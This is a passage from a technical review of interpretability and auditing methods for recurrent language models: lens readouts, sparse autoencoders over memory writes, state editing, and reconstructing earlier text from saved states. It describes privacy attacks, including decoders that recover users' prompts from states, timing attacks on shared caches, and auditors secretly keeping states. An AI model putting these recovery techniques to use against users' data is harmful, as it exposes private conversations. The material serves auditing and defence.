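| | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words recovered from the 80-word list | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Injected word reported | 0% | 4% | 49% | 94% |
| Target word in the top five | 65% | 77% | 91% | 79% |
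| Intended two-hop answer given | 1 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 16 of 90 | 5 of 90 |

The models rank in opposite orders in the first two rows. Mamba-1 had the most readable words but never reported an injected word. In the last row, one answer for each of the three Mamba models doesn't count, because the unedited model already gave it. That leaves 0 successes for Mamba-1, 1 for Mamba-2 and 15 for Mamba-3.

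The three kinds of result differ because they test different things. A readable word means the state has a component along a direction that, on average, makes the word more likely, but the model may not use that component for the current question. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the strongest lens directions from the state in each of Mamba-2's 33 middle layers, and the model still gave all 37 of its earlier correct answers. The model didn't need those directions in the state, though the information may have been available elsewhere.

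Making the model output a word shows that the direction has an effect, but some effect is expected because the lens is built from derivatives of the output. To change a two-hop answer, the edit must reach the layers that look up the second fact, in a form those layers can use, without making the model output the intermediate word. On Mamba-3, the guarded edit gave the intended answer in 16 trials when applied to the state alone, but in none when applied to the state and residual stream together. The joint edit made the model output the intermediate word in 74 of the 90 trials. For instance, when the edit replaced an elephant with a snake, the state edit produced the required answer, "tongue", and the joint edit produced "snake".

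Weak models also contributed to the low success rates. Before any edit, Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 questions correctly and Nemotron 49. In a separate run with the readout-only lens and an unguarded edit, Wang and Reid redirected 14 of the 29 answers that Mamba-3 had originally got right. That is much closer to the results of Gurnee and colleagues, who changed the answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So a state direction can sometimes carry a concept into later reasoning, but finding the word with the lens is not enough to predict when it will.

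### What the lens misses

The lens can miss content that the model uses, as it did with "May", partly because it applies the same average derivative to every text. Wang and Reid measured how much the derivatives vary between texts in Mamba-2's residual stream, but not in its state. The average cosine between derivatives from two texts was 0.03 at the first layer, 0.16 in the middle and 0.54 near the end, so the average derivative describes individual texts poorly at early layers.

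The fitting procedure also doesn't measure long-range effects. The fitting passages had at most 128 tokens, so the lens includes effects only up to about 110 tokens ahead, while a recurrent state may hold a detail for thousands of tokens before the model uses it. Even within the passages, most of the derivative's strength lies at short distances and at a few positions, according to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026).

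The evidence also comes mostly from small models. The pure Mamba models have at most 2.8 billion parameters, and in Nemotron, the one larger model, the lens leaves out the KV cache. Wang and Reid did not test any delta-rule models, such as Qwen3.8-27B or Kimi K3. The backward calculation should work for those too, because the gates in their delta-rule layers don't depend on the state either, but it is unknown how readable the result would be.

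Finally, the vocabulary limits what the lens can show. The lens has one direction per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, if at all. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that a list of active words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. This matters especially for a memory that stores pairs. The lens adds up the contributions of everything in the state, so for a text that pairs mango with wood and plum with iron, the lens might list all four words without showing which belong together.

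## Learning a dictionary of memory writes

The lens describes a state as a list of words, but the layer built that state from key-value pairs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of patterns from unlabelled examples, and a researcher can choose what form the patterns take. If each pattern is a key-value pair, the dictionary might show what a model typically writes to its memory.

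### Many patterns, few at a time

SAEs address a problem known as superposition: as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) puts it, a language model encodes more features than its vectors have dimensions. This can work if only a few features are present at any one token. An SAE approximates a vector h as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ, called atoms, are the same for every text and usually far outnumber the entries of h. An encoder computes the activations z from h, and nearly all of them are zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms to reduce the squared error of the approximation, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active atoms low. Researchers then label an atom by looking at the texts that activate it.

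Most SAEs work on the residual stream, so their atoms are vectors and can't replace a write to a matrix. A researcher could flatten a 128-by-128 memory matrix into 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary SAE on those. However, each atom, reshaped into a matrix, could then combine as many as 128 writes, whereas each token in Gated DeltaNet adds a single outer product.

### Atoms shaped like a write

An SAE released in May 2026 has atoms that are outer products themselves. Each atom v̂ᵢk̂ᵢᵀ combines a learned value with a learned key, so it needs only 256 numbers. In the main version, the activation of atom i is

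zᵢ = v̄ᵢᵀ S k̄ᵢ

The bars mark a second learned pair, which belongs to the encoder. The encoder reads the memory with k̄ᵢ and measures how much of v̄ᵢ comes back. It keeps the 32 largest activations out of 2,048 and sets the others to zero. Training minimises

‖S − Σᵢ zᵢ v̂ᵢ k̂ᵢᵀ‖²

plus a small term that makes idle atoms account for what the active ones missed. Each head gets its own dictionary, trained on about five million states from web text. The developers' equations put the key first in the model's write but the value first in the atom. Here the value comes first in both.

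This objective trains the atoms only to reconstruct the whole state, so it doesn't guarantee that an atom can replace an individual write.

The developers compared atoms restricted to outer products with unrestricted atoms in Qwen3.5-0.8B, using an unrestricted encoder for both. The restriction raised the error by 8% at layer 1, 4% at layer 9 and 75% at layer 17, where the state was less dominated by a single direction.

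### Swapping an atom for a write

In their main test, the developers replace a single write with an atom that is active at that position, then let the model continue. They measure how far this moves the next-token probabilities from the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For comparison, they also delete the write without replacing it, or replace it with a random outer product of the same size.

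They ran this test on one head in each of three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The atom gave probabilities closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. On a wider sample of 87 atoms from one of these heads, the per-atom average was 89.8%. The other heads in that layer gave similar results, so the chosen head was not unusually good.

| Model | Atom better than deletion | Positions |
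|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Gated DeltaNet | 92.4% | 4,851 |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 88.1% | 2,500 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Gated DeltaNet, one head | 48% | 600 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 48.3% | 395 |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.3% | 6,591 |

Doing better than deletion is an easy test for an atom to pass. In the most closely studied head, layer 9 head 4, the median divergence was 1.09 after deletion and 0.41 with the atom, a reduction of roughly 60%. Even with a typical atom in place, the model's most likely next token changed at about 40% of positions, compared with 63% to 70% after deletion.

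A successful swap also doesn't show that the atom describes what the token wrote. Atoms that typically pointed slightly away from the model's write, with a negative cosine, beat deletion at 91.5% of positions, compared with 92.7% for atoms with a cosine of at least 0.3.

Training the atoms as outer products also did not help in the model where the method worked best. The developers trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state of the same head and kept only the strongest component of its reconstruction, found by singular value decomposition. This beat deletion at 91.4% of positions, and the outer-product atoms did so at 91.3%. The outer-product form did help in Mamba-2, where an earlier run gave 76.3% for the ordinary SAE and 82.9% for the outer-product atoms.

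### Why the swap fails in other models

In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same training recipe produced atoms that did no better than deletion at the one head tested. The developers rule out poor training because the reconstruction error was lower than in the small model (5.6 versus 22 millionths). They conclude that rebuilding a state and replacing a write become separate goals in larger models. The comparison is weak because the raw error depends on how large the numbers in a head are. Within layer 9 of the small model alone, the error varied about 40-fold between heads, and the developers used the head with the highest error for comparison. It is still plausible that the two goals separate, since nothing in the objective connects them.

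DeltaNet showed the opposite mismatch. With a looser limit on active atoms, the best-aligned atoms in one head had a median cosine of 0.997 with the model's writes, yet the swap again did no better than deletion. The developers blame the lack of a decay gate, which leaves the state dominated by its whole history instead of recent writes. Deleting a write also changed the output very little, by a median divergence of 0.00023, so the swap had almost nothing to repair.

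The developers treat Mamba-2's write as a diagonal matrix and shape the atoms to match. But *SinkState* (2026) gives this write as vₜkₜᵀ, the same outer product as in other linear-attention layers. The weaker match between atoms and writes in Mamba-2 may therefore come from the choice of diagonal atoms and not from the architecture.

### Predicting the change in a token's score

The developers also derived a formula for how an added atom changes the score of a candidate next token. Suppose someone adds ε v̂k̂ᵀ to a Gated DeltaNet state at token s. The layer's later writes, if nothing else changes, cancel when the original run is subtracted from the edited one, and the difference δS between the two states evolves as

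δSₜ = αₜ δSₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ)

If the later keys are nearly perpendicular to k̂, the bracket has little effect and only the decay gates remain:

δSₜ ≈ ε (αₛ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ) v̂ k̂ᵀ

Reading this with the query multiplies it by k̂·qₜ and leaves a vector along v̂. The layer's output projection P carries that vector into the residual stream, where its dot product with the token's row w of the unembedding matrix contributes to the token's score:

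change in score ≈ ε G (k̂·qₜ) (P v̂·w)

G is the product of the decay gates multiplied by a correction for what happens between the layer and the output. If the correction is 1 and each of ten later gates is 0.95, G is about 0.6. An atom added at strength 1, with a key match of 0.5 and an output match of 4, then raises the score by about 1.2.

The formula leaves out several things that can change the edit's effect. A later token with key k̂ and full write strength would erase the edit completely. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) notes that Gated DeltaNet normalises its readout before the output projection. The effect therefore also depends on what else the head reads at that moment. The developers' version also folds P into G, although P changes a vector's direction and G is a single number.

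For one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the developers report a median R² of 0.98, where 1 means that the formula accounts for all the variation and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. They estimated G from the measured effects, separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token, so the 0.98 measures the fit to known results and is weak evidence of how well the formula would predict the effect of a new edit. It also applies only to the few most affected tokens. For the fiftieth most affected token, R² was about 0.05.

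A stricter test used the slow weights to choose a value direction for a given word, wrote that direction at one position, and compared the predicted and measured changes in the word's score. The score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was only 0.16, and R² was −0.06. Even the fitted formula failed on two other models, with an R² of −0.07 on Mamba-2 and −0.05 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen.

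### Editing the memory

The most impressive edit forces a chosen word into the model's output. Paulo and colleagues had already steered Mamba and RWKV through their recurrent states in 2024, but this edit targets a single head. The edit doesn't use the learned atoms. Its value direction is Pᵀw scaled to length one, which is computed from the slow weights and should raise the word's score most.

The developers wrote this direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write, and checked whether the word appeared in the next 20 tokens. For words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the word rose from 33.3% to 100%. The words in the other three groups didn't fit the context and started in about 10,000th place or lower. They moved up by thousands of places but never appeared, so the share across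 all four groups rose only from 8.3% to 25.0%.

The 300 trials with mid-ranked words reused 30 prompts, each with five positions and two target words. The success rate was 66.7% at half the strength, so it rose in exact thirds, from 33.3% to 66.7% to 100%. This suggests that the outcome depended on far fewer than 300 independent cases. Doubling the strength brought the overall rate back down to 16.7%. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

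Edits with the learned atoms had smaller effects. The developers chose one atom and found the token whose probability fell most when they deleted the writes at the atom's active positions. Deleting the write at 150 such positions lowered that token's probability by a median of 11%. Some drop was expected because of how they chose the token, and it had little practical effect because the token initially ranked about 68,000th. Adding the atom at 150 positions where it was inactive had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength.

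Another experiment reduced line breaks in text generated by Qwen3.5-4B. The developers applied the small model's dictionary to layer 9 and amplified the ten atoms in each head most specific to sentence boundaries. Amplifying them fivefold lowered the average over 40 prompts from 16.8 to 11.2 line breaks per 400 tokens. Amplifying them tenfold gave 13.4, compared with 19.0 for randomly chosen atoms. The developers picked the fivefold setting after seeing the results, but its effect remained significant after correcting for the number of settings tried.

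The label "active at sentence boundaries" was not a reliable guide to what amplifying these atoms would do. From that label alone, an inspector might well have expected more line breaks. A similar attempt with proper-noun atoms in another layer left the share of capitalised words unchanged, at about 8.6%.

### Most atoms are never active

In the most closely studied head, 1,732 of the 2,048 atoms (85%) were dead, meaning they were practically never active. That leaves 316 atoms to describe a matrix with 128 key channels and 128 value channels. The share of dead atoms was 88% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 89% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

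The share of dead atoms depends heavily on the training setup. In a separate comparison, the developers report 32% dead atoms for their encoder and 80% for an ordinary SAE, but with a smaller set of training texts, their encoder did worse, at 93% against 87%. A different way of limiting activity left only 16 atoms dead but kept about 1,142 active at a time, more than half the dictionary, which is too many for a sparse description.

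Dead atoms reduce what the dictionary can express. If the model writes something rare and no live atom matches it, the dictionary will represent it with the live atoms it has. So the memory may contain a password even if an audit finds no atom for passwords.

### Most atoms do not come back

The developers retrained the dictionary from different random seeds. Fewer than 1% of atoms had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

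Ordinary SAEs have this problem too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that often fewer than half of an SAE's atoms stay the same across seeds. But studies of ordinary SAEs, including *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), commonly count a cosine above 0.7 as a match. The difference is bigger than it looks, because the cosine between two outer products is the cosine between their values times the cosine between their keys. Two atoms whose values and keys each match at 0.7 have a cosine of only 0.49. So the 1% figure, though still very low, is not directly comparable with the results for ordinary SAEs.

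The two-pair example showed that we can't tell from a single matrix which pairs the layer stored. A dictionary adds the requirement that a few atoms from one fixed set explain each of millions of states. If this requirement were enough to identify the stored pairs, dictionaries trained from different seeds should have much the same atoms.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same vectors from GPT-2, an older transformer. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most atoms reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. The unstable atoms were active less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more to surface features such as word fragments. Removing four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones still damaged the model's predictions less. Together, the unstable atoms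 covered much the same set of directions in every run, but each SAE divided those directions into different atoms.

If the same is true of memory writes, an auditor could trust a finding about a group of atoms more than one about a single atom, but nobody has shown that it is. In the developers' tests of the write dictionary, the number of atoms aligned with the model's writes stayed similar across three seeds, but this count doesn't measure what each atom represents.

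### What this means for an audit

Suppose an auditor reports that atom 412 was active when a model refused a request. A second auditor who trains a new dictionary on the same head probably won't get the same atom, so checking the claim requires the original dictionary. The first auditor would need to archive that dictionary along with the saved state and the model's weights. Others could then repeat the measurement, but the atom might still be an accident of one training run.

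A better safeguard is to train several dictionaries and keep only the findings that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several SAEs, built new dictionaries from the atoms that recurred most often, and briefly trained the new dictionaries. These reconstructed the vectors about as well as ordinary ones. For recurrent states this would multiply the work, since each head needs its own dictionaries and Qwen3.8-27B has 2,304 heads. The auditor can also edit the state and measure the effect on the output, which provides evidence about the model even if the atom doesn't recur.

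Later dictionaries for Mamba models have used vectors again. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained one with 12,288 atoms on the residual stream of a 130-million-parameter Mamba. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 256-number layer vectors from a small Mamba that forecasts share returns.

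Roy and colleagues' atoms identified rising, falling and sideways markets with an F1 score of 0.398. The score had first been a perfect 1.00, when the inputs included some of the variables that defined the market labels and an extra training task taught the model the labels directly. An SAE trained on a Mamba with random weights scored 0.364, so almost none of the 0.398 depended on what the model had learned.

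## Reconstructing earlier text from a saved state

An investigator who has a saved state but no log may want to reconstruct the earlier text itself rather than a list of words or patterns. The state's capacity limits how much of the text they can reconstruct, and so does how much of it the model actually stored there.

### The counting bound

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for every model with a fixed-size memory. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. Once the model has read a text and starts to copy it, the copy depends only on the state, so the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different copies. But a vocabulary of D tokens allows Dᴸ different strings of length L. If all of them are equally likely, the chance of a wrong copy is at least

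1 − 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

A 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, but there are 456,976 four-letter strings, so a model with such a state can copy at most 0.22% of them, however large its slow weights are. The same limit applies to any method of rebuilding a text from a saved state.

The published experiments are far below this limit. Mamba-130M, the smallest of the original Mamba models, has 24 layers with 1,536 channels each and 16 numbers per channel, for a total of 589,824 numbers, or 9.4 million bits at 16 bits each. One token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so 256 random tokens need about 4,000 bits. The state can hold more than 2,000 times that, so the bound would rule out reliable copying only beyond roughly 600,000 random tokens. Ordinary text needs fewer bits because it is partly predictable. Jelassi and colleagues similarly note that a state of just 1,000 numbers at 32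 bits could hold at least 2,000 tokens.

Experiments by Jelassi and colleagues show that models leave much of this capacity unused. They gave pretrained models a passage twice, followed by its first word, and checked whether the models would complete a third copy. A transformer with 410 million parameters did far better than a Mamba with 2.8 billion, although the larger Mamba models had enough bits to hold the passage. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba copied no strings of 300 tokens correctly.

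The contents of a state also depend on what the model has been told to look for. In another test, small models had to find a short sequence in a string and give the tokens that followed it. On strings longer than any in their training, recurrent models performed perfectly if they were given the sequence before the string, and badly if they were given it after. Details that an earlier instruction asked for may therefore be much easier to recover from a saved state than details that had not yet been mentioned.

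### Training a decoder to write the text out

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, measured how much text a decoder can recover from Mamba's state. A pretrained Mamba with frozen weights processed a passage. Its final state became the starting state of the decoder, a second copy of the same model, which they trained to reproduce the passage token by token. They used 200,000 training samples from a version of The Pile, the collection Mamba was trained on, and trained a separate decoder for each of seven passage lengths from 4 to 256 tokens.

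ROUGE F1 measures the overlap between a reconstruction and the original, with 100 for a perfect match. On 700 new passages, reconstructions from the 130-million-parameter model scored 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. The 4-token score is weak evidence of long-term memory, because the decoder also received the short convolution's buffer, which can hold the last four tokens. Larger models generally did better on long passages, although the 790-million-parameter model beat the 1.4-billion-parameter model at 64 and 256 tokens.

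Reconstructions were less accurate for some kinds of text than for others. In 256-token stretches of news text, reconstructions from the smallest model omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of the tokens in organisation names, compared with 22.7% and 12.3% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. With the smallest model at 256 tokens, reconstructions of mathematics problems scored 41.6, compared with 69.7 for web pages. Reconstructions of tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, compared with 65.3 for versions of the same tweets in Standard American English.

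The omission rate compares only how often a token appears in the original and in the reconstruction, so a number that turns up in the wrong sentence counts as kept. Wrong numbers were typically two or three characters long and took two edits to correct, so an investigator who reads "57" in a reconstruction can't assume that the original was close to 57.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that numbers are reconstructed poorly because each one is rare. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. But the decoder may have been guessing tokens rather than reading them from the state, and rare tokens are also hard to guess.

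### How much is guesswork

The decoder is also a trained language model, so even if a state contained only the information that the text was a contract, the decoder could write a plausible contract that shared many common words with the original.

Random numbers cannot be guessed from context. When Hossain and colleagues gave the smallest model 256 random number tokens, the score was 0.5. Reconstructions of ordinary passages also left out more when Mamba predicted the passage poorly. Guessing by the decoder would produce both results, but so would efficient storage. A model that predicts text well needs to store only the parts it fails to predict, and the decoder can legitimately fill in the rest. Strings of random numbers are also unlike the decoder's training text, so it may have failed to read a state that did contain them.

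A baseline that trains the same decoder on states from other passages, or on states set to zero, and scores it the same way would show how much the decoder can achieve by guessing. Bell (2026) notes in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* that his transformer experiments lack this control, so he can't tell how much of a decoder's remaining 1.1% accuracy came from knowledge of language. Hossain and colleagues don't report it either, so we don't know how much of the 66.6 came from the state.

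Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze a small transformer and trained a decoder to rebuild 512 tokens of text from only the transformer's last vector. The decoder got 5.01% of tokens right, compared with 4.67% in a control that used an untrained transformer. Training the transformer to predict text had therefore added almost nothing that the decoder could use.

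A decoder can also fail to recover information that the saved state contains. Badger tested this with encoders he had trained to preserve their input. One such encoder and its own decoder reproduced 91.8% of tokens. When he froze an encoder of this kind and trained a new decoder for it, accuracy was 77.0%. A reconstruction score can be too high because of guessing or too low because of a weak decoder, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the second problem.

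A single reconstruction, like a log, can be checked by replaying it through the model and comparing the result with the saved state. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used this check on GPT-2 in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. By the end of a 10-token prompt, the total mismatch was about ten billion times as large for wrong reconstructions as for correct ones, so they could detect errors without seeing the original. In a recurrent model the check would be weaker for old tokens, whose traces may have decayed below the rounding error.

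### Beginnings, middles and ends

Hossain and colleagues contradict themselves about which part of a passage Mamba loses. They write that the earliest tokens go missing up to six times as often as the latest ones, but the caption of the graph they cite for this describes more errors at later positions. Their method makes the question harder to settle, because the decoder writes from left to right and an early mistake can cause later errors even if the state still held the end of the passage.

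In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) tested recall by prompting the model directly instead of using a separate decoder. They gave Falcon Mamba, a pure Mamba model with 7 billion parameters, lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", and then prompted it with "Mike likes". Recall was best for statements at the beginning and end of the list and worst for those in the middle. The drop in the middle was smaller when the verbs varied.

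Decay explains the latest statements' advantage in recall, since the model has updated its state the fewest times after reading them. Adding random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall at every position, especially for the most recent statements.

For the earliest statements, Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels that barely decay. They multiplied together the decay factors at every token after the first and selected channels where the product was at least 0.7 for more than 70% of the channel's numbers. Over 100 tokens, a product of 0.7 requires an average factor of about 0.996. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most such channels, they set the channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement, which clears what the channels held at that point. This sharply reduced recall of that statement, while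 doing the same to equally many random channels had little effect. The results on a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba were similar, though weaker on longer lists, where the model already had trouble recalling the first statement.

These slow channels would be a sensible place to look for the opening of a long text, such as the operator's instructions. But the experiment measures only what the model can retrieve when asked a question, so a statement in the middle of the list that it can't retrieve may still be partly present in the state.

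### Undoing an update

Instead of decoding, an inspector can run the recurrence backward to recover an earlier state. If the model updates its state by plain addition, an inspector who knows the last key and value can subtract their outer product. Nothing else needs to be reversed because, in Irie and Gershman's terms, the matrix that carries the old state forward is the identity. In Mamba, the inspector also has to divide by the decay factors.

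The delta rule needs more care. Rearranged as before, the Gated DeltaNet update is

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

*Geometric and Dynamic Scaling in Deep Transformers* (2026), which applies the same operation from layer to layer, shows that the bracket multiplies whatever lies along a key of length one by 1 − βₜ. If βₜ is less than 1 and αₜ isn't zero, the inspector can reverse this:

Sₜ₋₁ = (1/αₜ) (Sₜ − βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ) (I + [βₜ/(1 − βₜ)] kₜ kₜᵀ)

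In the earlier two-pair example, with no decay and the second write at half strength, the matrix has rows (0.82, −0.24) and (0.3, 0.4) after that write. Reading it at k₂ gives (0.3, 0.5), which is half the old content plus half of v₂. Subtracting half of v₂ leaves (0.3, 0), and doubling this gives (0.6, 0), exactly what the matrix returned for k₂ before the second write.

At full strength, the factor 1 − βₜ is zero, so reading at k₂ returns v₂ = (0, 1), whatever the matrix returned before. Two earlier matrices that differed only in what they returned for k₂ would become identical after this write, and no calculation on the new matrix could recover which one came before it. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes writes in a related layer as projections, and a full projection can likewise map different inputs to the same output.

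The value v₁ was recoverable after a full-strength second write only because k₁ has a component perpendicular to k₂. If the second token had used k₁ as its key, the write would have permanently erased v₁ from that head, although other heads, other layers or a KV cache might still contain the same information.

In practice, rounding limits how far back updates can be undone. Undoing a write of strength 0.9 multiplies any error along the key by ten. Undoing 1,000 steps with a decay gate of 0.99 multiplies errors by about 23,000, which can turn a 32-bit rounding error into an error of more than one part in a thousand.

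The inspector also needs every key, value and gate from the stretch being rewound, which in effect means having its text. The method could help when a log covers only the latest part of a conversation. In the first layer, keys and gates depend only on the current token and the few before it, so the inspector could rewind that layer, use the recovered states to compute the second layer's inputs, and continue upward. This would give an approximate state for the moment where the log begins, and a decoder could then try to reconstruct the missing earlier text from it. For a hybrid model, the inspector would also need the attention layers' cache.

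Developers can also design a model so that its state can be rewound. *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes recurrent networks that store the information each step is about to discard and restore it when the steps are reversed. The aim was to reduce memory use during training. *Depth Memory* (2026) mentions a newer technique for Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet called ReplaySSM, which keeps the latest writes in a separate list and merges them into the state only when the list is full. A snapshot taken before the merge would contain those writes individually, so they could be read without rewinding the state.

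### Why transformers give back more

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer produces different final vectors for different prompts, except at parameter values that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same final vector.

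The proof treats the entries of the vector as exact real numbers, which can carry unlimited information. The counting bound applies once the numbers are rounded. GPT-2's smallest version has 768 numbers per vector, or 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision, so a single vector can't distinguish all possible strings of more than 786 tokens. The theorem also doesn't cover recurrent layers.

Every prompt has its own vector, but recovering the prompt still requires a way to search for it. Nikolaou and colleagues' method, SIPIT, uses the vector at every position. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces it. It then finds each later token the same way, using the tokens it has already recovered. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes at most about a million attempts, and a gradient-based search usually finds each token much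 sooner. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

Earlier text can be recovered much more accurately when more detail is kept per token. Bell's decoder got 7.8% of tokens right from one GPT-2 vector and never recovered a whole text. With one vector per token, it recovered 94% of 32-token texts exactly. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B.

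| What the researchers had | Length of text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per token, GPT-2 (Bell) | 32 tokens | 94% of texts exact |
| One vector per token, Llama-3-8B (Dong and colleagues) | 4,112 tokens | Overlap score 86.9 |
| Last vector only, Llama with 1 billion parameters (Badger) | 256 tokens | 6.0% of tokens correct |
| Recurrent state, Mamba-130M (Hossain and colleagues) | 256 tokens | Overlap score 66.6 |

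A high overlap score is easier to get than a high count of tokens in the right place, so these results are only roughly comparable. Still, the recurrent state seems to fall between a single vector and a full set of per-token vectors in how much earlier text can be recovered from it.

Reconstructions from GPT-2 and Mamba also contain different kinds of errors. On GPT-2, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly, depending on how many candidates they checked. Most of their errors were in common function words, and they recovered content words almost perfectly. Mamba's reconstructions lost numbers and the names of organisations, which are often critical to an investigation.

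### Privacy when states are saved or shared

Nikolaou and colleagues call a transformer's hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and say that anyone who stores them should have the same data-protection duties as someone who stores the prompt. They note that Hamburg's data protection commissioner has argued that a model's parameters aren't personal data, but this argument concerns training data, not what a model computes from a user's message.

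A recurrent state is a less complete copy, but that doesn't make it anonymous. Reconstructions from even the smallest Mamba's state recovered about half the numbers in news text, and those from the 1.4-billion-parameter model's state recovered more than three quarters. A thief who also has the model can load the state and ask about the conversation, without a special decoder. Errors are another risk, because a reconstruction may attach a plausible but false figure to a real person.

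According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), services usually encrypt their traffic with users but leave KV caches unencrypted, both in storage and when sending them between machines. Saved recurrent states also need to be encrypted. Encrypting an archived state doesn't reduce the quality of the model's output, because the model doesn't use the state while it is in storage.

Adding noise is a worse option. Bell tried 1,536 noise settings on transformer vectors. None kept the model's top prediction unchanged at least half the time while limiting the best attacker to picking the right text from a list no more than half the time. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a reversible scrambling of the KV cache that reportedly reduces reconstructions to noise with almost no loss of accuracy. It is unclear whether a similar scheme would work for recurrent states.

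Sharing a cache between users creates a leak even if the attacker never sees a state. *CachePrune* (2026) explains that an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and time the response. A fast reply suggests that the server reused a cache entry because somebody had already sent that text. Servers that reuse checkpoints of recurrent states are open to the same attack, although the guess has to match everything up to the checkpoint. Limiting reuse to a single user's session stops the attack but loses much of the speed gained from reuse.

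Dong and colleagues also consider an auditor who receives internal states for safety checks and secretly keeps them to reconstruct users' prompts. Even without the model's weights, an attacker who could collect states for their own texts reached an overlap score of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Giving auditors states instead of conversations therefore doesn't keep the conversations from them.

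## Comparing a test-time-trained memory before and after use

Most memory matrices start each text at zero, so everything in them comes from that text. A test-time-trained memory starts from weights learned during training, which then change as the model reads. To see what a text added, an inspector has to compare the memory before and after the model reads it.

### The inner loop

The memory is a small network f with weights W. For each token, the layer computes a key, a value and a query in the usual way, then measures how badly the network predicts the value from the key:

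ℓ(W) = ½ ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

It takes a gradient step, which changes W slightly in the direction that lowers this loss:

W ← W − η ∇ℓ(W)

Here η is the step size. The layer then passes the query through the network to get its output, f(q; W). Researchers call this cycle the inner loop. The outer loop is the model's ordinary training, which adjusts the slow weights, including the memory's starting weights W₀, so that the whole model predicts text well with the inner loop running. The outer loop pushes the memory to return accurate values only as far as this helps the predictions.

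Published designs differ in what they update and how often:

| Design | What changes | Inner objective | Gradients computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | One matrix | Squared error | At every token |
| TTT-MLP | A two-layer network | Squared error | In small blocks, typically of 16 tokens |
| Titans | A small network, with momentum and decay | Squared error | In small blocks |
| LaCT | A gated network of three matrices, usually with momentum | Inner product of output and value | In chunks of 512 tokens or more |
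| TTT-E2E | Ordinary MLP layers in the last quarter of the model | Next-token prediction | In batches of about 1,000 tokens |

When the memory is a single matrix, the gradient step is the delta rule, so DeltaNet is the simplest case. LaCT trains its memory to maximize the inner product f(k)·v instead of matching the value v exactly. With momentum, each step also repeats part of the earlier steps.

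Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the key-value objective. Their TTT-E2E is a transformer whose attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens. Some of its MLP layers (the feed-forward networks between attention layers) keep training on next-token prediction as it processes text. These layers store no key-value pairs, so the change in their weights resembles that from a short fine-tuning run. A toy version had no attention and, without the weight updates, could predict from only the current token. The updates brought its predictions almost to the level of full attention over 128 tokens, so the changed weights must have carried information about the earlier text.

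Comparing snapshots of a model's weights can be misleading if the model updates them in chunks. TTT-E2E takes a gradient step only when a batch is full, so its weights may be identical before and after a 300-token message. Until the batch fills, the message is only in the attention layers' cache.

### Subtracting the starting weights

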